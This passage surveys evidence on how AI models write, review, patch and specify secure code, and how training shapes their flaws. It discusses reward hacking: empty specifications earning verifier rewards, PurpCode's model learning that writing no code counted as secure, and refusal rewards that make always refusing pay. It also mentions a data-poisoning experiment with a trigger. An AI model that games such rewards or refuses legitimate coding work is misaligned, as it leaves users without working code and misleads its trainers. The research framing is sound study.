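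*Less is More* (2022) tested whether security checklists help developers find vulnerabilities during code review. Developers found more when told to focus on security, but adding a security checklist brought no further improvement, even one tailored to the code. A few developers ignored the checklist or read it only after the review. The result was surprising because earlier studies had found that checklists help reviewers find more problems in general.

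This experiment predates today's AI assistants, and it tested a list that reviewers were free to ignore. A review of a protocol against its standard can be stricter, with the reviewer recording which line of the draft performs each required check. A blank entry means the check may be missing. This method would probably have exposed the missing address check in Cloudflare's library, but it is untested. There is better evidence for simply telling reviewers to look for security problems.

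**Writing the threat model before reading the draft** has also not been tested with human reviewers. The closest evidence is Kabanov's finding that AI models produced more secure code when they had to write a threat model first, but those models were writing code, not reviewing it. The practice is worth trying because a reviewer who starts with the draft may assume that the protections it lists are the ones that matter, much as a model that sees faulty code may copy the fault into its specification. Bitchat's white paper described respected encryption and temporary keys. A reviewer who had first written down "nobody can pose as Alice by copying her public key" would have had to look for the step that prevents it.

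## What automated checks and AI reviewers catch

Software can check every draft as soon as it is written, which no team of human reviewers could do. Most tools compare the draft with a list of known patterns, so how much they catch depends on what is on that list.

### Static analysers and a logic solver

A static analyser lists suspicious lines of code, each with the rule it matched. Simple rules flag calls to dangerous functions, such as C's strcat, which joins two strings without checking that the result fits in the memory set aside for it. Tools such as CodeQL can also trace data from an untrusted source to where it can do harm. All of these tools miss flaws that nobody has written a rule for.

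Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tried to measure that blind spot. They gave each of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 programming requests and collected 3,500 programs. There were 100 requests each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and user input. Their detector, Cobalt, searches a program for risky patterns. For some patterns, it then uses the logic solver Z3 to check whether any input could trigger the fault.

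A typical case is a C program that reserves memory for n four-byte numbers. It multiplies n by 4, which can cause an integer overflow like the one in Lean's runtime. Cobalt uses Z3 to check whether 4 × n can be smaller than n. Z3 might return n = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times that is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program reserves room for one number and then writes more than a billion of them.

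Cobalt reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Z3 found a triggering input for 1,055 of the findings. The other findings, nearly half, are pattern matches, the same kind of evidence an ordinary static analyser gives.

Blain and Noiseux compared Cobalt with other tools on a smaller set of 250 programs. Cobalt flagged 162, while Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used analysers, together flagged 19 (7.6%). The paper's abstract attributes the 7.6% to six tools, but three of the other four checked only the C programs, and CodeQL checked only the 90 programs for which Z3 had found a triggering input. The six tools caught two of those 90, and only because both programs also used strcat.

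Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes Cobalt, and their comparison used Cobalt's findings to define what counted as a vulnerability. It therefore measures how often other tools' results match Cobalt's, not how often Cobalt is wrong. Z3's results don't show this either, because they apply to a formula that assumes 32-bit arithmetic and an attacker who can choose n. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the same n would not cause a wraparound and the program would try to allocate about four gigabytes. Blain and Noiseux ran seven selected examples, and six failed as predicted, so at least some of the findings are real.

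The headline rate of 55.8% also depends largely on the choice of requests. Cobalt flagged 87% of the programs for integer arithmetic and 67% for memory allocation, but only 25% for cryptography. Without the first two categories, the average would be about 42%. A solver also has its greatest advantage over pattern matching in those two categories. It is still plausible that ordinary analysers rarely detect this kind of overflow, and a clean scan is poor evidence that a program has none.

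Static analysers also raise false alarms. AI agents can help filter these out, but Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *Sifting the Noise* that aggressive filtering can discard real vulnerabilities too.

### Why a model can find a flaw it wrote

Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 of the programs with a Z3 finding back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o identified 12 of 18.

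A model asked for code tends to write what usually follows such a request, and much of the C code on the internet allocates memory without checking for overflow. In a review, the model has the finished program to examine and only one question to answer, and the wording of that question makes a list of weaknesses a natural reply.

When Blain and Noiseux added a security instruction to the original requests, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation hardly improved. Reviews therefore seem to work partly because the model has finished code to examine. This fits Kabanov's result that a separate security review improved code even after the model had written a threat model.

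The 79% may overstate the models' ability because, according to Cobalt, every program in the test was vulnerable. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, so a fair test also needs safe programs.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI agents on 265 code changes that had introduced a vulnerability and, as a control, on a fixed version of each. xAI's Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a security tool called Codex Security, found 47.5%. Neither reported the original flaw in any fixed version, so they were not simply guessing. But Grok reported only 4% fewer problems in the fixed versions than in the flawed ones, so most of its findings must have been about something other than the original flaw, and a developer would have to check those too.

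### AI reviewers on a company's own flaws

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested AI reviewers on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. In one test, the reviewer was given the code change that introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the codebase as it stood just before the fix. The reviewer was not told whether there was anything to find. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the reviewer's findings would have largely removed the known flaw.

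| Flaws found | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the change that introduced them (40 flaws) | 52.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| In the existing codebase (49 flaws) | 61.2% | 71.4% | 36.7% |

When a model missed a flaw in a code change, it usually reported nothing. The prompt encouraged this with an instruction to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. For 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening any files. These were mostly small changes, such as a new setting or a one-line edit, which often introduce authorisation flaws unnoticed.

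Sonnet 4.6 read far more files but often stopped too early. It would find an authorisation check on a neighbouring function and assume it also covered the code in question. In one case, both Sonnet and GPT-5.5 noticed code that bypassed authorisation. Sonnet called it unconventional coding, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. As with the onboarding system that Sygnia tested, a reviewer can see the danger only by checking who can make the request.

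In three cases, GPT-5.5 opened a file that used the default settings of SnakeYAML, a library for reading data files, and reported nothing. Those settings can let an attacker run code on the server, a flaw that has been listed in the public vulnerability database since 2022. Sonnet found the flaw reliably by searching for files likely to contain it.

The percentages are rough. GPT-5.5's 52.5% has a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 67%, and GPT-5.5 was judging its own work. The judge could not decide on 7 of Sonnet's 40 code changes, and the study counted these as not found. The codebase test was easier than a real search. Its prompt listed the files to audit and included worked examples of common flaws, and the test kept only flaws that an AI judge could recognise from their descriptions.

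### False alarms and disagreement

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure false alarms, because a finding that matches no known flaw may still be real. Measuring false alarms requires checking each finding individually. In a test of older agents, described on DZone, researchers reviewed more than 400 findings by hand and found that only 14% of Claude Code's and 18% of Codex's were real vulnerabilities.

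Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* tested newer models, and 64% to 71% of their findings were real. But without the product Semgrep sells, the reviewers found only 9% to 13% of the known flaws. At those rates, Opus 4.8 would report 126 of the flaws in a codebase with 1,000, raise about 50 false alarms, and miss the other 874. When it ran inside the product, Opus found 43.5% of the known flaws. In all these tests, a finding from an AI reviewer is worth investigating, but a report with no findings is weak evidence that the code is safe.

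Different models also find different issues. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, and 121 potential issues remained after Echo removed duplicates, false positives and other unusable reports. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

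By these numbers, each model found on average about 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%. Their average share of all the flaws in the projects would be lower if there were others that no model found. A team that acted only on findings reported by all three models would have discarded all but one of the 121 issues.

### An AI review of a cryptography paper

The best-known success of AI review in cryptography involves a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), a short proof that lets someone check the result of a long computation without repeating it. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced a SNARG for all problems in NP (roughly, those whose solutions are easy to check). Its security relied only on learning with errors, a well-studied lattice problem, while earlier constructions had needed idealised models or much less standard assumptions. According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*,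 researchers celebrated the result until Guan announced a few days later that it had a bug she and Yogev could not fix.

An AI model used internally at Google found the bug after researchers gave it the paper, as Guan, Yogev and David Woodruff explain in their section of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026). The prompt had the model write a review, check it for invented errors, revise it, and check it again before giving a final version.

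The flaw was that the construction did not fully satisfy its definition. The scheme uses a random value to compress a long proof into a short digest called a shadow. The definition required any two valid proofs that agreed on the part being examined to have the same shadow for every random value, but the construction guaranteed this only for nearly every value. Honest users would almost never hit an exception, but an attacker could search for one and use it to prove a false statement.

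The model also raised less relevant objections, so people still had to decide which ones mattered. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that this objection was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev agreed, withdrew the claim and kept the parts of the paper that still held.

This is strong evidence that AI review can find a subtle error in a new security proof. However, the error was new and people had made it, so this is not an example of a known flaw in an AI-written draft. It also gives no catch rate. zkSecurity asks how the method would do on a large sample of papers and how many false positives it would produce, but there seems to be no answer yet.

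### Does a different model make a better reviewer?

zkSecurity's own impression, from testing an auditing tool that it sells, is that review works better when a different model does it. The company adds that it doesn't know why this happens, or whether it happens at all. The theoretical reason is that a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers, accepts this risk for models of the same family.

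In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested the idea on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each contained five planted errors, most of them unrelated to security. A single review by GPT-5.4 scored slightly better than one by Opus in a fresh conversation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One review by each model, combined, found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%).

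Two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 against 82, out of 145), so that result is weaker evidence for mixing models than it seems. GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The scoring also probably put Opus at a disadvantage, because a program matched keywords in each review with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English. On code alone, Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4.

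Opus did significantly worse when asked to review its work a second time in the same conversation than when asked to review it in a new one. Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort. It is unclear whether switching models also helps, although Echo's results suggest that several models together find more than any one of them.

### Testing specifications with planted faults

An AI reviewer can also judge a formal specification, but software can test what the specification accepts, which it can't do with prose. Mutation testing does this by planting small faults in a program and checking whether the verifier rejects each faulty version, called a mutant. If a mutant still passes, the specification may be too weak to rule out that fault.

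Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give a good example. A Java method called changeCase turns lowercase letters into uppercase and the reverse, and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification with two mistakes:

- **Its precondition is too strong.** It excludes valid inputs such as "+", which the method handles correctly.
- **Its postcondition is too weak.** It says only that a lowercase letter must produce some uppercase letter. A method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass, and for other inputs any result is allowed.

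The verifier accepted this specification. An older benchmark's mutation score, the share of mutants that fail verification, does show a problem:

| Specification of changeCase | Mutants rejected, out of 33 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (accepts any result) | 3 | 0.09 |
| The model's flawed version | 12 | 0.36 |
| Exact | 31 | 0.94 |

The exact specification cannot score 1, because two of the mutants behave like the original. The empty specification should score 0, but it scores higher because the verifier failed on three mutants for a reason unrelated to the specification. The score also doesn't show what to repair. Removing the faulty precondition fixes one of the two mistakes but raises the score only to 0.39.

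Spec-Harness therefore gives the precondition and the postcondition two scores each, one for accepting what they should and one for rejecting what they should. It tests them on recorded inputs and outputs, some of which it alters. For example, if it changes the correct output for "a" from "A" to "Q", the postcondition still accepts the wrong output, so it is too weak. The precondition rejects the valid input "+", so it is too strong.

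Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 verified specifications from AI and older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones. When coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, received four scores as feedback, they wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, even on tests they had not seen.

The method is poor at catching known flaws because it treats the existing program's outputs as correct. If that program is vulnerable, a specification that describes the vulnerability can get a perfect score, and a mutant that repaired the flaw would count as faulty.

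Planted faults could also help test protocol models. Someone with a Tamarin model of Lowe's repaired protocol could delete B's name from message 2 and run the prover again. If Tamarin still proved every claim, the model would be missing something, such as the dishonest user that Lowe's attack requires.

### Running a specification on examples

Tests from an independent source avoid the problem of treating faulty code as correct. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Models read each problem and wrote a formal specification in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The researchers then ran the specification on particular inputs and outputs, much as Post2Exe does.

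In one of the simpler examples, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that only requires the answer to be the position of a 20 would also accept 3. Testing the specification with this wrong answer shows that it fails to require the first position.

Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs. These are especially useful because they target mistakes people actually made. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without the tests that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so those tests caught many specifications that were too permissive.

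An AI judge was less reliable than the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had failed a test and approved 49 (25.7%). This comparison slightly favors the tests because it includes only errors they had already caught. A judge might also notice errors that no test covers.

Verifiers probably accept many flawed specifications. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran example tests on specifications that the verifier had accepted, and 23.6% failed. Of those that passed, the verifier could prove only 63.2% equivalent to a reference specification. A failed proof doesn't establish a difference, so some of the others may also be right. But one specification for choosing the shortest list from a collection required the answer to have the right length and didn't require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

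Reference specifications can be wrong too. VerusEval selected 61 suspicious ones out of 762 and judged that 36 probably had a defect. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed comparison with the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

All these tests check whether a program computes the right answer. To test a security requirement the same way, someone has to supply attacks as the examples to reject. For known flaws, they can use published attacks.

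### From a detected flaw to a checked fix

Once a check has found a flaw, an AI model can write the repair, but the repair needs checking as well. The password company 1Password tested this on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, all of which required changes in several places. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix. The other 6,080 had these outcomes:

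- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% fixed it but altered other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the last group further. Most of these patches (49.3% of all patches) left at least one route to the flaw open, and only 4.5% of all patches added a new vulnerability.

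More than a third of the successful fixes were fragile because they blocked one route to the dangerous code but left the code itself in place. One vulnerability, in the Spring AI library, let an attacker's text reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often neutralized particular characters in the text, but the proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, so that other characters could not cause the same harm. 1Password reports that 17% of patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

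A fragile patch can pass the most obvious test, which is to repeat the known attack and check that it fails. In Cloudflare's OAuth library, for example, a patch that refused one malicious return address would stop attacks using that address, but an attacker could register another. A good test therefore has to include addresses that the patch's author has never seen.

Wrong information about the cause reduced the clean-fix rate to 15%. The effect of correct information is less clear because press reports in August gave a rate of 65%, while 1Password's page, revised in October, gives 31%. The two figures may count different things.

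The grading was also unreliable. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that quotes the full paper, GPT-5.5 and Opus graded the patches and agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. For one Linux kernel vulnerability, 248 patches contained a bug that was also in the maintainers' first official fix, which the graders had as their reference answer. The graders caught the bug in 24 of those patches, and counting the other 224 would raise the overall rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% to about 8%.

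The critique's accusation of disinformation goes too far, since 1Password's researchers reported these problems themselves and released the patches. But the critique is right that the study has no human comparison. The Linux maintainers' first fix was also faulty, so we can't conclude from the 26% figure that AI does worse than people on such difficult repairs.

Security tests can also reject valid fixes. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) had to correct five tests that did this when a fix differed from the official one. The models' success rates then rose by three to seven percentage points.

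Anthropic told 1Password that patch generation has outpaced verification. It recommended running the patched program to check the fix, with experts as final reviewers. Repair seems to lag behind discovery in an AI-assisted bug-hunting project by Trail of Bits. By its public count, the project has reported 2,036 potential bugs in open-source software, of which 466 have a merged fix and 213 have a proposed fix that is still open. Some of the rest may not need a fix, because the total includes reports closed during triage. The reports include missing checks that let go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted web tokens, accept encryption keys shorter than the message's stated method required.

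## How training puts known flaws in and what training removes them

Patching a flaw in one program does not stop a model from writing the same flaw in the next. To prevent that, we have to change what the model tends to write, and it helps to know where those tendencies come from.

A language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of public writing and code. It learns what usually comes next, even when that is insecure. Developers then train it further on selected examples, and often use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can pick up a flaw in the first stage, and a badly chosen scoring method can preserve the flaw or make it worse.

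### Old versions without their corrections

When a programmer fixes a vulnerability, the old version of the file stays in the project's history and in any copies others have made. A training collection can therefore contain the flawed version, unmarked. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for such files in The Stack v2, a public collection for training code models. They compared its 583 million distinct file versions with the histories of nearly all public open-source projects.

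"Cracks in The Stack" reports that 17% of the files in The Stack v2, a collection of code used to train language models, had a newer version, and that 17% of those updates were bug fixes. About 3% of the collection, or 17 million files, therefore had a corrected version elsewhere. An edition with duplicates removed still contained code affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

These counts are rough because Jahanshahi and Mockus identified fixes by keywords in programmers' notes about each change. Another 58% of the files had never changed. The researchers suspect that few people used these files, so the lack of a fix is poor evidence that they are safe.

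### One flaw over fifteen years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, come closest to tracing a flaw from its source into AI-written code. They studied a popular JavaScript snippet that serves files from a folder to a website's visitors. The snippet adds the path a visitor requests to the end of the folder's path. Because ".." in a path means "go up one folder", a visitor can use it to read files elsewhere on the server. Gemini made the same kind of mistake in Morkonda and colleagues' image-serving test.

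The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted that the code was safe, at least one of them after testing it. Testing in a web browser is misleading because browsers normally remove the ".." before they send a request, and an attacker can use a program that doesn't. In 2015 the snippet reached Mozilla's documentation for developers, which kept it until 2022, and Stack Overflow, where the page has had more than 758,000 views. Several programming courses also taught it. Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed the flaw in 1,756 open-source projects by attacking isolated copies. The correction was in the comments below the code, so people who copied only the code didn't copy the correction.

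The group then asked eight chatbots or chatbot settings, including GPT-3.5 and several modes of Microsoft's Copilot, to write a simple file server ten times each. Of the 80 programs, 76 had the flaw. When the group asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 still had it.

The last step in this chain is an inference. The snippet was very probably in these models' training data, but nobody retrained a model without it to see what would change. Joining one path to another is also the obvious way to write a file server, so a model or a beginner might make this mistake without having seen the snippet. Akhoundali and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the vulnerable projects or the teaching materials influenced the chatbots more.

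Other papers make the same kind of claim with less evidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) cites training data as the cause of AES code that uses ECB mode and hard-coded keys, and Blain and Noiseux suggest the same cause for missing overflow checks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper traces an output to its source. In *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on training data and generated code. Ten of them connect vulnerable training examples with vulnerable output, but the review lists tracing outputs to their origins as an open problem.

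### Changing the data to test the cause

A better test is to train the same model on two sets of data that differ only in their insecure code. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tried this with 113,811 Python functions, of which the static analyser Bandit flagged 6,965 (about 6%). They trained one model on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones, then gave both the same five requests.

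The result is too weak to settle much, because both models wrote mostly broken code. They differed most clearly in a database lookup, where the model trained on unfiltered code put the username directly into the database command, while the model trained on filtered code used placeholders, as a parameterised query does. Neither version ran as written. Both models also seem to have started from CodeT5, which was already trained on other code, so the filtering covered only part of their training data.

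*Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that varied the amount of vulnerable code in the fine-tuning data (the examples used to train an existing model further). As that amount increased, the share of vulnerable output rose more than proportionally. Deliberately poisoning the training data can also introduce flaws. In one experiment covered by He and colleagues' review, researchers added malicious hardware designs with a particular trigger to the training data, and the model then reproduced the malicious part when a request contained the trigger.

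So insecure examples can cause insecure output. It is less clear how much of the insecure output that models ordinarily produce comes from such examples, and cleaning the data may help less than hoped. In another comparison from the same review, removing code with syntax errors from the training data lowered the share of invalid programs only from 7.13% to 6.68%.

Models can probably repeat a flaw without having memorised a file that contains it. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, 2026) measured how much better eight open code models did on material they had probably seen in training than on new material. The advantage was unexpectedly small for CVEFixes, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes, which suggests that the models had learned general patterns. If so, deleting every copy of one insecure snippet would not remove a flaw that the models had learned from many similar ones.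 Insecure code seems to matter less in a prompt than in training, since *SoK* (2025) reports that models did not learn vulnerabilities from insecure code in their prompts.

### Good recall, weaker judgement

The same training collections contain standards, textbooks and vulnerability reports, and models remember these quite well. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, December 2025) tested five models on six levels of task, from recalling facts to designing systems. At the lowest level, the models answered multiple-choice questions. At higher levels, they explained and repaired vulnerable code, wrote threat models for 26 deliberately vulnerable web applications, and did projects from a university course.

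| Model | Course questions answered correctly | Threat models, marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 88% | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 89% | 81.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88% | 68.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 79% | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 77% | 48.6 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models do well at recall and much worse at evaluation and design. The table supports this for some models. The first three had almost the same recall, but the marks for their threat models differed by up to 24. GPT-5-Mini, however, did well at every level, and Gemini's mark rose to 87.4 at a setting that made its answers more random. The levels also used different tasks and marking schemes, so a lower mark at a higher level may partly reflect stricter marking.

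The marks for threat models may be too high, because many of them were for the expected parts of a report, such as an overview, a list of assets, a diagram and at least five documented threats. An AI model can earn some of these marks just by following the format.

The study also lists 51 recurring misconceptions. One is that a system can stop people from opening each other's records by accepting only POST requests, the kind that a web form usually sends, without checking who is asking. That restriction would not have fixed the onboarding system that Sygnia tested.

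A plausible explanation for the gap is that models learn to describe weaknesses from security articles but learn to write programs from existing programs. This would also fit their ability to recognise flaws in their own code, although none of these studies tested the explanation.

### When an empty specification earns more

Reinforcement learning can add a problem that was not in the data. Suppose a model writes a specification, a program and a proof, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts them and 0 otherwise. An empty specification then gets the same reward as an exact one, and it is much easier to prove.

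Take two options with made-up acceptance rates. The verifier accepts the model's work 95% of the time if the specification is empty, and 60% of the time if it is exact, because the proof is harder. The average rewards are:

- Empty: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
- Exact: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60

If the model chooses the empty specification with probability q, its average reward is 0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 + 0.35q. The reward rises with q and is highest at q = 1, where the model never writes an exact specification.

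Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average. If q starts at 0.5, the average is 0.775. On average, empty specifications earn 0.175 more than that and exact ones earn 0.175 less, so training makes exact specifications rarer even though they often earn the full reward. This happens even if the model does not intend to cheat.

One repair is to plant ten faults in the program and multiply the reward by the share of them that the specification rejects. The empty specification then gets no reward. But a third specification that rejects eight of the ten faults and passes the verifier 85% of the time would get an average reward of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, more than the 0.60 for the exact one. Rewarding only specifications that reject all ten faults would remove this advantage. Even then, a specification that rejects all ten but misses a fault that nobody planted could get a higher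 reward than the exact one.

When training scores code only with functional tests, a program with a hard-coded key passes the same tests as one that loads its key safely, so the reward doesn't teach the model to choose the safe version. If the safe version is longer and fails more often for unrelated reasons, training makes the model more likely to write the unsafe one.

This argument about incentives is not evidence that training has produced empty specifications. The program that satisfied a sorting specification by always returning an empty list shows that a model can exploit a weak specification, but it came from a test of already trained models. Nobody seems to have published a training run that rewards the verifier's acceptance and tracks whether specifications become emptier.

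There is evidence from a closely related case, AI-written code. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with rewards of 0 or 1 for secure code. The model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, also describes reinforcement learning that led models to write trivial code.

### Fine-tuning on insecure and secure pairs

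A direct way to train a model not to repeat a security flaw is to use pairs of programs, one with the flaw and one with the fix. If the two are otherwise identical, the difference between them isolates the choice that makes the code secure. Training on secure programs alone would also teach the model many things unrelated to security.

The quality of the pairs matters more than their number. In one study that He and colleagues describe, training on hand-selected security fixes led to safer code and more working code than training on an unselected set about 19 times as large. Fixes collected automatically can include unrelated edits, and the training data doesn't mark which edit fixed the flaw.

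Human fixes can teach a model about flaws that no analyser has a rule for. But they cover only flaws that somebody noticed and repaired, and most are probably of common types. Many examples of parameterised queries probably wouldn't teach a model to tie a return address to a login request. To find out, researchers would have to leave whole types of flaw out of the training pairs and test the model on them.

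### Putting security into the reward

Reinforcement learning can instead score code that the model has just written. The main difficulty is rewarding secure code without also rewarding useless code, and recent projects have approached this in different ways.

The *PurpCode* project changed its reward after the model learned to write nothing. A secure program now earned 1, a refusal without code 0.8, and a vulnerable program 0. The researchers still rewarded refusals because a model should refuse malicious requests, and they considered a refusal better than vulnerable code.

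This still leaves a strong incentive to refuse. If a model's code would be secure with probability p, writing it gets an average reward of p, so refusing gets a higher reward whenever p is below 0.8. A model that writes secure code 70% of the time would get more reward by always refusing, unless another part of the training penalised needless refusals.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot, gave partial credit instead of rewarding only code that passed every test, and subtracted points for Bandit's warnings. Partial credit helps because weak models rarely pass every test, and if 99 of 100 attempts earn 0, the model has almost nothing to learn from. But the penalty teaches a model to avoid only what Bandit flags, such as weak cryptography or running a user's text as code, so a login server that doesn't check a return address would lose no points.

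SecCoderX, the system in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), replaces the analyser with a second model trained to detect vulnerable code. This model could in principle detect flaws that have no fixed pattern. It could also make mistakes that the code-writing model learns to exploit, as when a solver keeps revising a proof until its grader no longer finds the error.

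To discourage empty or very short answers, SecCoderX compares each new program with what the model wrote before the security training. The program earns a high security reward only if it also keeps the earlier version's structure. This takes less work than writing tests for every task, but a program can keep that structure and still not work. The comparison may also discourage good fixes that change the structure. Cloudflare's missing address check needed only a small addition, but Bitchat had to replace its whole key exchange.

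### Fewer warnings or safer programs?

Kadam compared these approaches under the same conditions, which most of the original studies did not do. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and an automatic ranking picks one. This is fair because a method that calls the model eight times should do better than eight ordinary attempts, not just one.

Kadam used the model Gemma 4 31B to test 66 techniques for making code more secure, faster or easier to maintain. By raw score, 51 improved on a single ordinary answer. Only one beat best-of-n sampling by more than the 95% margin of error, and 22 did worse. If none of the techniques were really better than best-of-n sampling, chance alone would still put about 2.5% of them, or one to two of the 66, above that margin.

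The security techniques reduced the number of warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure. In a separate comparison across four models, fine-tuning beat best-of-n sampling only on the static analysers' issue counts. If the same analyser's rules are used to choose training examples and score the result, a lower count may just mean that the model has learned not to trigger those rules.

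These results are a good reason to distrust any study that reports only a drop in warnings. Among the results in Kadam's review that show a gain on the quality a technique targeted, nearly three in ten give no figure for correctness. Security training may still be useful, since the 66 techniques were tested on one model and some may need more careful tuning or a different starting point. Existing training has left plenty to fix, as leading agents still wrote working but insecure code for about 40% of the SusVibes tasks.

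### Training specifications to reject faults

Mutation testing can select training examples as well as judge finished specifications. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, July 2026) describes SpecCoder, which trains models to write assertions inside a program.

One of their examples is a program that merges overlapping time intervals, which works only if it first sorts them by start time. An assertion that each interval starts no later than the next one catches a program that sorts by end time instead, while an assertion that the list has at least zero elements catches nothing because it is always true.

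The training data came from programs that had passed more than 30 tests. A language model inserted one-line faults in each, and the researchers kept the faulty versions that passed some tests and failed others. Another model then wrote assertions for the correct program and revised them after seeing how they performed. Its work entered the training set only if every assertion held on all correct runs that reached it and rejected at least 90% of the relevant faulty versions. This rules out empty or trivial assertions whenever there is a fault to reject.

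Le-Anh's group fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on these examples and tested them on 150 new programming-contest problems. The table shows the averages for the three models.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions that reject at least one faulty version | 39.3% | 83.4% |
| Share of faulty versions rejected | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Correctness on runs of the right program | 0.48 | 0.63 |

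The gain in rejecting faults is large. The last row is less encouraging because the smallest model scored only 0.44 for correctness after training, and assertions that fail on correct programs raise false alarms. Still, the rise in correctness is a good sign, since stronger assertions are easier to get wrong.

SpecCoder's training examples added assertions without changing the program, so this method poses less risk to working code than security fine-tuning does. The test problems were new but came from the same kind of programming contest as the training problems. None of the work concerned attackers. If a program passes its tests but has a security flaw, SpecCoder treats the program's behaviour as correct and trains the model to write assertions that allow the flaw.

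SpecCoder used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples, rather than reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test the reward argument. But it shows that developers can collect strong specifications automatically if they require more than acceptance. For security, developers could plant published faults, such as a removed certificate check or a nonce that never changes.

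### CrypSteer

In October 2026, Lu's group described CrypSteer, a method that needs no further training, in *Many Repairs, One Direction*. CrypSteer leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and alters its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each piece of text.

The group built 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in one cryptographic decision, such as a random or a constant salt. The pairs cover ten types of misuse in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. CrypSteer then works in four steps:

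1. It runs both programs in a pair through the model and subtracts the insecure program's average activations from the secure one's. The difference is called a repair vector.
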